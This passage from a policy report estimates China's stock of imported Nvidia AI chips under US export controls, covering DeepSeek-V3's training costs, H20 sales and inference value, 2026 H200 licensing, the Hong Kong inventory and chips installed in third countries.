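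TechNode (2023), citing the same Wall Street Journal story, reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had placed about $5 billion in orders for 2024. Nvidia now expected to cancel them. These orders probably overlapped with the $4 billion reported in August. At H800 prices, $5 billion would have bought between 143,000 and 200,000 chips. The orders were worth about as much as all the A800s and H800s that Nvidia is estimated to have sold in China, so the stock from this period could have been about twice as large if the rule had come a year later.

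The 2023 rule closed the gap by removing link speed as a criterion, and Nvidia designed its next China-specific chip, the H20, to fit the new performance limits.

### DeepSeek-V3

V3 became the best-known example of what these chips could do. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, less than 2 percent of the estimated number in China. Its technical report gives the following costs:

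| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training to follow instructions and match human preferences | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

This amounts to 57 days of continuous use of the cluster. The $2 rate is DeepSeek's assumption about the rental price of an H800.

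DeepSeek states that the total covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Some of those experiments were large. To test 8-bit training, for example, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. V3 also learned reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which had its own training costs. The total also excludes salaries.

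Buying the hardware costs far more than renting it for two months. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that an eight-chip H800 server sold for about $280,000. At that price, the cluster's 256 servers would have cost $72 million. Based on cost estimates by Zhao and colleagues, a network of this size would add about $9 million. The $5.6 million figure is an estimate of the cost of repeating the run on rented chips, for a company that already knew how to train the model.

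DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible, although some people doubted its training figures, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, the same time 2,048 chips need for 2.664 million GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10 percent below DeepSeek's total. That estimate starts from the model's published size, which anyone can check because DeepSeek released the parameters, but outsiders cannot verify how much text DeepSeek used.

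### Whether V3 shows that the controls failed

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely stop a targeted country from building models close to the best available. V3 performed as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better, though it was trained with one-eleventh of the GPU-hours on slightly inferior chips. Nearly all of the reduction in GPU-hours came from the model's design, since V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token. Export controls on chips do not prevent such improvements, and DeepSeek published its methods, so other Chinese companies can copy them. Each improvement also makes the chips already in China more useful.

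The opposing argument is that V3 depended on a mistake in the 2022 rule. The controls were meant to keep chips as capable as the H100 out of China, but for a year they allowed sales of the H800, which was nearly as good for training. By this reasoning, V3, which was released 14 months after H800 sales ended, is evidence about the link-speed test but only weak evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had predicted in its analysis of the 2023 rule that Chinese companies would rely on stockpiles of imported chips and on less advanced chips, at least in the short term.

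DeepSeek's statements also suggest that the controls limited it. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A Chinese AI company has an interest in criticizing the bans, but the small cluster is consistent with the complaint.

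The two sides are partly judging the controls by different aims. If the aim was to stop China from producing any model near the frontier, the controls had failed by December 2024, whatever the reason. If it was to limit Chinese companies' computing power, V3 is weaker evidence of failure. American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods on much larger clusters.

The argument about the one-year gap persuasively explains where DeepSeek got its chips, but it is less convincing that a better rule in 2022 would have prevented V3. The 2,048 H800s had the rated computing power of about 6,500 A100s. High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s and would have kept them under a stricter rule. Training V3 on the A100s would have been harder and probably slower, because they have slower connections and lack the 8-bit format.

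## H20s sold to China from 2024 to 2025

The H20 is the most numerous AI chip in China's pre-control stock. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million there between February 2024 and April 2025, more than three times the estimated number of A100s, A800s and H800s combined. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. Estimates of how many H100s the stock is equivalent to therefore differ by a factor of eight, depending on which of these features they compare.

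### The October 2023 limits

Under the October 2023 rule, CSET explains, three things decided whether a chip fell under the controls: its total performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. For data center chips, the limits work out as follows:

| TPP | Performance density at which a chip needs a license for China |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
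| 1,600 up to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Any |

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed license applications for China under a presumption of denial, so in practice Nvidia couldn't sell China any chip that needed a license. The lower limits were meant to catch chips that had passed the 2022 test but that the Bureau called "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily).

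The density limits favored physically large chips. With the H20's TPP of 2,368, a chip escapes only if its density is under 3.2, so it needs an area of more than 740 square millimeters:

2,368 / 3.2 = 740

Nvidia already made a die that big for the H100, measuring about 814 square millimeters. It used the same design for the H20 but removed most of the arithmetic capacity, which cut the performance density from 19.4 to 2.9.

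The rule did not limit memory and no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 full NVLink speed, which it had reduced on the H800. Most of the specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
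| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| NVLink speed, both directions (GB per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 400 | 57% |

Nvidia designed two lesser chips for China under the same limits, the L20 and L2, which the count of lawful sales leaves out.

### How many Nvidia sold

Nvidia disclosed about a quarter of the estimated $17.9 billion in H20 revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025. For the previous fiscal year, Epoch AI assigns the H20 about 13 percent of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue, or $13.3 billion, based on China's share of the company's revenue in 2024.

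Press reports put the price of an H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024 and about $12,000 that summer. Epoch AI uses averages of $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025:

$13.3 billion / $12,200 = 1.09 million chips

$4.6 billion / $11,400 = 0.40 million chips

The sum, 1.49 million, nearly matches the 1,495,352 H20s that ChinaTalk reports from Epoch AI's data. At 0.15 H100e each, those chips equal 223,658 H100e, about half of ChinaTalk's total for lawful foreign purchases.

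With Epoch AI's full price ranges ($10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025), the same revenue would correspond to between 1.24 and 1.79 million chips, or 185,000 to 268,000 H100e. The 13 percent share is also uncertain because it covers all of Nvidia's business in China, including gaming cards. Each percentage point of compute revenue corresponds to about 84,000 H20s.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million, for more than $12 billion. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also estimates that roughly one million Nvidia GPUs were lawfully delivered to China that year, though this figure may come from the same analysts. The H20 count is still more reliable than the A100 count, because Nvidia made the H20 only for the Chinese market.

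H20 sales were speeding up when they stopped. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about the last ten weeks, compared with an average of $3.3 billion per full quarter in the year before. Chinese buyers may have been stocking up in case of new controls. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 also gave them a new reason to want chips suited to running models.

### The license requirement and its reversal

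On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. The October 2023 limits did not restrict it, and the new requirement applied to the H20 because of features that those limits had let Nvidia keep.

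Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s in inventory and on order that it could not deliver. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales but China sanctions take a multibillion dollar toll* reports that it also had to forgo another $2.5 billion in shipments planned for that quarter. At $11,400 each, those shipments would have been about 219,000 chips and would have made the stock in China 15 percent larger.

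The government changed course within months. In July, after Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump in person, Nvidia announced that it would receive licenses to resume sales. Under terms that followed in August, Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers tied to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the US Constitution prohibits export duties. Colette Kress told investors in August that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15 percent into effect, and Nvidia's annual report confirmed in 2026 that it never did.

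Demand in China initially looked strong. Chinese companies had ordered about 700,000 H20s, according to a report in The Information cited by Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia ordered another 300,000 from its manufacturer. Then the Cyberspace Administration of China told Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other large companies to pause new purchases while it investigated whether the chips contained tracking features or backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did and attributes the suspicion to bills in the US Congress that would have required such features in future chips.

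Other Chinese agencies added to the pressure. On September 15, antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them products degraded to comply with American rules. Another agency endorsed efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centers, including one for computing performance per watt. The H20 would do badly on such a measure because it performs about a quarter as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 altogether, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

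### Deliveries after April 2025

Very few H20s reached China lawfully after the license requirement. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, though it sold some of its inventory elsewhere. The company thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Nvidia instead took in about $60 million under all the licenses granted in August:

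$60 million / $12,000 = 5,000 chips

That is about 0.3 percent of the number sold before April. A 15 percent share of the revenue would have brought the government $9 million. Tom's Hardware had calculated that the government would receive at least $1.26 billion from the 700,000 chips on order.

These 5,000 chips arrived under license, so they are not part of the pre-control stock. IFP expected Beijing's restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow in scope, because Chinese manufacturers could not meet domestic demand. But in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. Excluding smuggled chips, the count of 1.5 million has hardly changed since April 2025.

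### AMD's MI308X

AMD sold a China-specific chip, the MI308X, in the same period. The chip came under the same license requirement, and AMD wrote off $800 million. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese buyers have purchased 32,500 MI308Xs, which it converts to 21,523 H100e.

The conversion for the MI308X is almost certainly too high. It implies 0.66 H100e per chip, or a TPP of about 10,500, but under the October 2023 limits any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for China. An MI308X that AMD could sell without a license was equivalent to at most 0.30 H100e, so 32,500 of them would come to less than 9,900 H100e. If the conversion is wrong, the error adds only 2 to 4 percent to ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 H100e for all lawful purchases.

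### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and use each one in a multiplication and an addition. For example, a model might have 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, and use all of them for every token. It would take up 70 gigabytes and fit on either chip.

For each token, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the model's 70 gigabytes of parameters at 4.0 terabytes per second, but less than half a millisecond to perform the 140 billion operations. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle about 97 percent of the time, and making them faster would barely speed up token generation. An H100 finishes the arithmetic even sooner but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters. The H20 can therefore generate 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with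 48 for the H100.

Companies that serve models try to avoid this waste by handling many requests together in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every request in the batch, so a larger batch requires more arithmetic but no more reading of parameters. The H20 runs out of arithmetic capacity at about 37 requests, and the H100 at about 295.

| Requests handled together | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second | H20 as a share of H100 |
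|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 119% |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 | 119% |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 | 44% |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,140 | 15% |

These are theoretical maximums for the example model, calculated from the chips' rated speeds. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 requests per batch. Below that, memory bandwidth is the better guide to the H20's performance. In very large batches, the H20's relative speed falls to 15 percent, its value in H100e.

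The H20 does relatively better in long conversations. For each request, the chip also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and rereads many or all of them whenever it generates another. Requests from different users can't share this data, so larger batches don't reduce the amount read per request. Blablová and Rahman therefore describe memory bandwidth as especially important for long inputs and outputs. The H20 also has more room for the data, with 26 gigabytes left after the example model is loaded, compared with 10 on an H100. An operator can batch hundreds of long requests only by spreading the model over many chips.

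Processing the user's prompt differs from generating a response because the chip already has all the prompt's tokens and can handle them together. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore acts like a batch of 1,000. An H20 would take about 0.5 seconds to process such a prompt, and an H100 about 0.07 seconds.

### The stock measured by memory bandwidth

Counting by bandwidth changes the size of the H20 stock dramatically:

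1,495,352 × 4.0 / 3.35 = 1.79 million

Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s in China equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the usual figure of 224,000. Their share of the old stock also rises, from about half to around 85 percent, based on ChinaTalk's counts of the four main Nvidia models.

Published comparisons of the H20 and H100 disagree about as widely as the two measures do. Tom's Hardware calls the H20 3.3 to 6.7 times slower in AI workloads, based on rated arithmetic speeds, but the lower figure uses an H100 specification that is half the correct one. IFP says the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, and ChinaTalk leans toward the same view. None of the three gives measured speeds for both chips running the same model, so the claim that the H20 is better at inference also rests on specifications.

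There is some evidence that judging the H20 by arithmetic speed alone undervalues it. Huawei's Ascend 910B has about two and a half times the H20's rated 16-bit speed but only 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the H20 performed better than Chinese chips in real use, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's more mature software probably explains part of that advantage.

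The H20's memory capacity also gives it an advantage in running some of the models Chinese companies most want to use. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold all of DeepSeek's R1 in its original format, while a server with eight standard H100s or eight A100s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little.

Prices suggest that an H20's value was between what its arithmetic speed and its bandwidth would each imply. According to Epoch AI, an H20 cost an average of $12,200 in 2024 and an H100 $28,200, so buyers paid 43 percent as much for the H20. They would have paid about $4,200 if they had valued only arithmetic speed, and nearly $34,000 if they had valued only bandwidth. This is weak evidence, because Chinese customers could not lawfully buy an H100 and were choosing between the H20 and domestic chips. But these prices are hard to reconcile with an H20 being worth either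 a seventh of an H100 or more than a whole one.

### Training and reinforcement learning

H100e is the right measure for ordinary training, in which a model learns from existing text, because the chips process thousands of tokens at once and their arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. Based on rated speed, it would take about 13,700 H20s to replace the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. The chips alone would have cost about $167 million at 2024 prices, and coordinating so many would have been harder. Even so, 13,700 is less than 1 percent of the H20s in China.

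Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models such as R1, combines both kinds of work. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts depends heavily on memory bandwidth, particularly when the model writes long chains of reasoning. Adjusting the parameters is ordinary training and depends on arithmetic.

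Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. As a rough estimate for the example model, if each chip generates 37 attempts at a time and then trains on all of them, an H20 completes the whole cycle at about 41 percent of an H100's speed. With ten attempts at a time, the figure is about 73 percent. The H20 stock would then be equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 1.1 million H100s for reinforcement learning. Large batches lower the H20's value, and developers have reason to use them because no user is waiting for an answer. Longer attempts raise its value.

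A company with several kinds of chips could do better by generating attempts on H20s and updating the parameters on H800s. The bandwidth figure would then be about right for the H20s' share of the work, if the batches stayed small or the attempts were long.

Chinese companies do not necessarily assign their chips this way. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, because Huawei's software is prone to crashes and poorly documented. Any H20s they kept for training would be doing the work they are least suited to, so the low count in H100e is accurate for those chips.

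## H200s licensed for China in 2026

The H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, is the most powerful AI chip the company has lawfully sold to China. It exceeded the October 2023 export limits, so Chinese companies could not lawfully buy it until the United States began granting licenses in 2026. The licenses restrict who may use the chips, a restriction that owners of the older A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s never had to accept.

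An H200 has the same logic die as an H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its peak arithmetic speed is also the same, so it counts as one H100e, or about 6.7 H20s. It reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

### From ban to case-by-case review

In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China. A month later, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip from the previous generation. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

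The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Exporters still need a license, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900.

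The rule caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It measures both amounts in TPP, which is equivalent to counting chips when applied to a single model. It counts all American shipments from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the license application, so the allowance grows with American purchases and does not shrink when American owners retire their chips. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, so it appears Nvidia could not use this policy to export another chip made only for China, like the H20.

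Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay any American orders, and that producing them will not take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory there must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the transaction.

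The screening requirements cover both the buyer and anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military users and organizations on the Entity List must not have access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users not disclosed in the license, unless the Bureau agrees.

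Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy. Reexports and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to the foreign operations of Chinese companies. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter. A tariff on imports is easier to defend under the Constitution than the 15 percent share of H20 sales that the government had sought.

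### Two governments' approvals

By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that each could buy up to 100,000 H200s. For ten companies to buy the maximum, a million chips in total, the 50 percent cap would require American customers to have received 2 million H200s first. That is half the number of Hopper chips, including H100s, that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China through October 2025, so the cap might well have stopped sales before the companies used their full allowances.

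Beijing's restrictions took effect long before that. Every purchase also needs approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planning agency, which for months approved almost none. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped under the licenses.

That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The Information reported that the total might be under 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

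ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. Each delivery has almost five times the rated computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told them they could send those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

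### Sales through October and the November halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At Hopper prices between Huang's average of $25,000 and Epoch AI's of about $30,000, the sales amount to:

$2.4 billion / $30,000 = 80,000 chips

$2.4 billion / $25,000 = 96,000 chips

If Nvidia raised its prices by 25 percent to pass on the tariff, the range would be 64,000 to 77,000 H200s. It would also be lower if the $2.4 billion included complete servers.

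Reuters reported in November that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If "several" means between three and six, these companies received 30,000 to 60,000 chips, fewer than Nvidia's revenue suggests. The figures would match if eight or nine of the ten approved companies had each received about 10,000. Otherwise, some of the chips Nvidia sold were probably still in Hong Kong.

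On November 17 Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

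Beijing's import restrictions are the most likely reason for the halt in licensed sales, since American licensing policy had not changed and Chinese customers still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia stood to lose little revenue by stopping, because the licensed sales made up only 2 percent of the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter.

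### The inventory in Hong Kong

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. It attributed the number to two people familiar with the matter and did not say who owned the chips.

Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese customers had not paid for most of the chips stored in Hong Kong. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $18 billion, at least six times Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales that quarter. Earlier sales can't make up the difference, because so few chips had shipped by mid-July. Even if every chip Nvidia sold that quarter had stayed in Hong Kong, more than 500,000 of the stored chips would have been unsold.

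That is close to a figure reported in August. Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong news report, cites the Financial Times as saying that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in inventory, mostly reserved for Chinese customers. The report does not give their location. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia owned most of the Hong Kong chips and had moved them there to await Beijing's approval.

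This explanation would mean that Nvidia paid a large tariff on chips it had not yet sold, which would be odd. To reach Hong Kong under the January rule, the chips would have had to pass through the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff, which is $3.75 billion on $15 billion of goods. The bill would be smaller if customs officers valued the chips below their sale price. Server manufacturers might own some of the chips instead, since Kress's figure for sales to China may leave out chips that a manufacturer bought elsewhere and later shipped to Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong, or include chips that were expected but had not arrived.

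Nvidia's accounts don't settle the question. A charge as large as the one it took for undelivered H20s would have lowered its gross margin in the latest quarter by about 4 percentage points, and the margin fell by only 0.2. But Nvidia may have owned the H200s and still expected to sell them, in China or elsewhere, and the quarter ended three weeks before Kress announced the halt.

American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since December 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped listing it as a separate destination. The January 2026 rule, which names only China and Macau, therefore covers Hong Kong too. Under American law, an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China, so it needed a license and should count toward the 50 percent cap. Chinese customs, however, does not yet treat the chip as having entered the mainland.

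A licensed buyer could probably move its chips from Hong Kong to its own data center in Shenzhen without another US license, if its existing license covered that site. Selling the chips to another Chinese company would be an in-country transfer, and the Bureau applies a presumption of denial to applications for such transfers.

Chinese companies could also use the chips in Hong Kong, with Beijing's consent, but the city has too few data centers and limited power. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

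### How much the H200s could add to the stock

The Hong Kong inventory alone would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all earlier lawful purchases of foreign AI chips, which is 460,000 H100e, with an upper limit of 570,000.

| | H200s, each equal to 1 H100e | Share of all earlier lawful purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 | 4% |
| Estimated sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | 80,000 to 96,000 | 17 to 21% |
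| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 44% |
| Reported inventory in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 130% |
| Maximum under licenses for ten companies | 1,000,000 | 217% |

These rows overlap, so adding them together would double-count chips. The second row is the best estimate of what China had gained by November 2026, though some of those chips may not have reached the mainland. The inventory would add more H100e than the H20s did, but less memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, 600,000 H200s equal about 860,000 H100s, roughly half of the 1.8 million for the H20 stock.

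Intermediaries have also brought small numbers of H200s into China by indirect routes. Any that arrived without a license should be counted with smuggled chips. A larger addition could come from Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards, at list prices totaling over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them and a later rule restricts the card, they will become part of the pre-control stock.

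### Arguments over an irreversible sale

The US government can stop issuing licenses, but it has no practical way to take back chips that Chinese companies have installed. Much of the disagreement over the H200 is about what the United States gets in return for computing power that China will keep.

Supporters of H200 sales can argue, as Howard Lutnick did for the H20, that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy the next generation, and Huawei loses customers whose money and experience would help it improve. But this benefit depends on continued sales. If sales stop after the first deliveries, China keeps the chips and its companies have a stronger reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

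The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the January rule by arguing that its conditions would make exports more transparent and keep the destination country's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. Licensed sales give the government information about buyers and users that it lacks for smuggled chips, but much of this information comes from the buyers themselves. The threat of refusing the next license is also less effective when no more shipments are planned.

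IFP argued against the sales in December 2025, chiefly because H200s would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic chips. It estimated that China's 2026 production of AI chips would provide only 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as US production. It also expected Beijing to guarantee a market for domestic chips regardless of Nvidia's sales. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. IFP expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 exports were unlimited.

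Events since then support part of this argument. Server prices on the mainland tripled, which suggests that domestic chips were not meeting demand and that more H200s would have added to the total supply, at least in the short term. Beijing also protected its own chipmakers, as IFP predicted, but by restricting the H200. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers because China had no comparable chip and had not limited imports. H200s added far less to China's supply than in IFP's scenarios of unlimited exports.

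It is also uncertain how long the chips will matter. IFP found that developers had used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, and expected the H200 to remain useful for such training beyond 2026. It calculated that an H200 cluster delivers 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as one built from Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, when both use 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, but Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot. If developers learn to train large models with 4-bit numbers, an H200 cluster would deliver 20 percent as much performance per dollar as a B300 cluster. China's H200s would then lose much of their value relative to American clusters, though they could still be better than anything Chinese companies could buy at home.

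The chips in Hong Kong are a partial exception to the problem of recalling exported chips. If Nvidia still owns them, an American company controls them and could sell them to customers in other countries, subject to any license requirements there. Nvidia loses that option for each chip once a Chinese company buys it and takes delivery.

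## Chips installed in third countries before those countries were restricted

Chinese companies also use large numbers of Nvidia chips outside China, in countries that could import them without a US license until recently. The October 2023 controls required licenses for sales to the Gulf states. The November 2026 controls extended this requirement, with some exceptions, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They also require data centers to get a license if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, in some cases even if the chips arrived years earlier. These rules treat Hong Kong, which reportedly has an inventory of H200s, as part of China rather than a third country.

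### What each region could import

| Destination | License required since | Most advanced Nvidia chip available before then |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2022 | A100 |
| Gulf states | October 2023 | H100 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | November 19, 2026 | Blackwell chips such as the B200 |

The United States imposed broad controls on technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and extended them to the A100 in a letter to Nvidia that August. Nvidia said it had no customers in Russia, but Russian companies may still own A100s that they bought in 2020 or 2021. Those chips would now be about five years old or more.

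Buyers in the Gulf could import A100s from 2020 and H100s for about a year before the October 2023 controls. Any restricted chips that reached them later should have been licensed, so the pre-control stock in the Gulf is at least three years old. Nvidia does not publish unit sales for the region.

The stock in Southeast Asia is much newer and may still grow slightly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

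Export rules are stricter for Chinese-owned data centers in these countries. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China and Russia. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore needed a license to receive H100s in 2024, but a Malaysian or American company could import the same chips into Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance.

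### Counts for Southeast Asia

Malaysia has attracted much of the region's data center investment, but its government lacks proper records of who buys chips there. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that this made the new rules hard to enforce, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names.

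Other official figures are poor substitutes for a count of chips. Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, as Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported. At 700 watts each, that would be enough for 33.6 million H100s:

23,500 megawatts / 700 watts = 33.6 million

ChinaTalk cites an estimate that leading chip designers had sold only 20 million H100e worldwide. Even if servers and cooling double the power needed per chip, most of the 23,500 megawatts must be planned capacity or serve other kinds of computing. Investment totals are no better as a measure of installed AI chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but that money also pays for buildings and power equipment.

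The best-documented importer in the region is Megaspeed, which reportedly had at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That would be $88,000 for each of the 136,000 GPUs, about twice the price of an expensive chip, so the deals probably included other equipment and chips that had not arrived by late 2025.

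It is also uncertain how many of Megaspeed's chips are still in Southeast Asia, since Nvidia's inspection found the equivalent of only about 86,000. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether the company diverted chips to China. Any diverted chips should be subtracted from the count for Southeast Asia.

### Chips that Chinese companies use remotely

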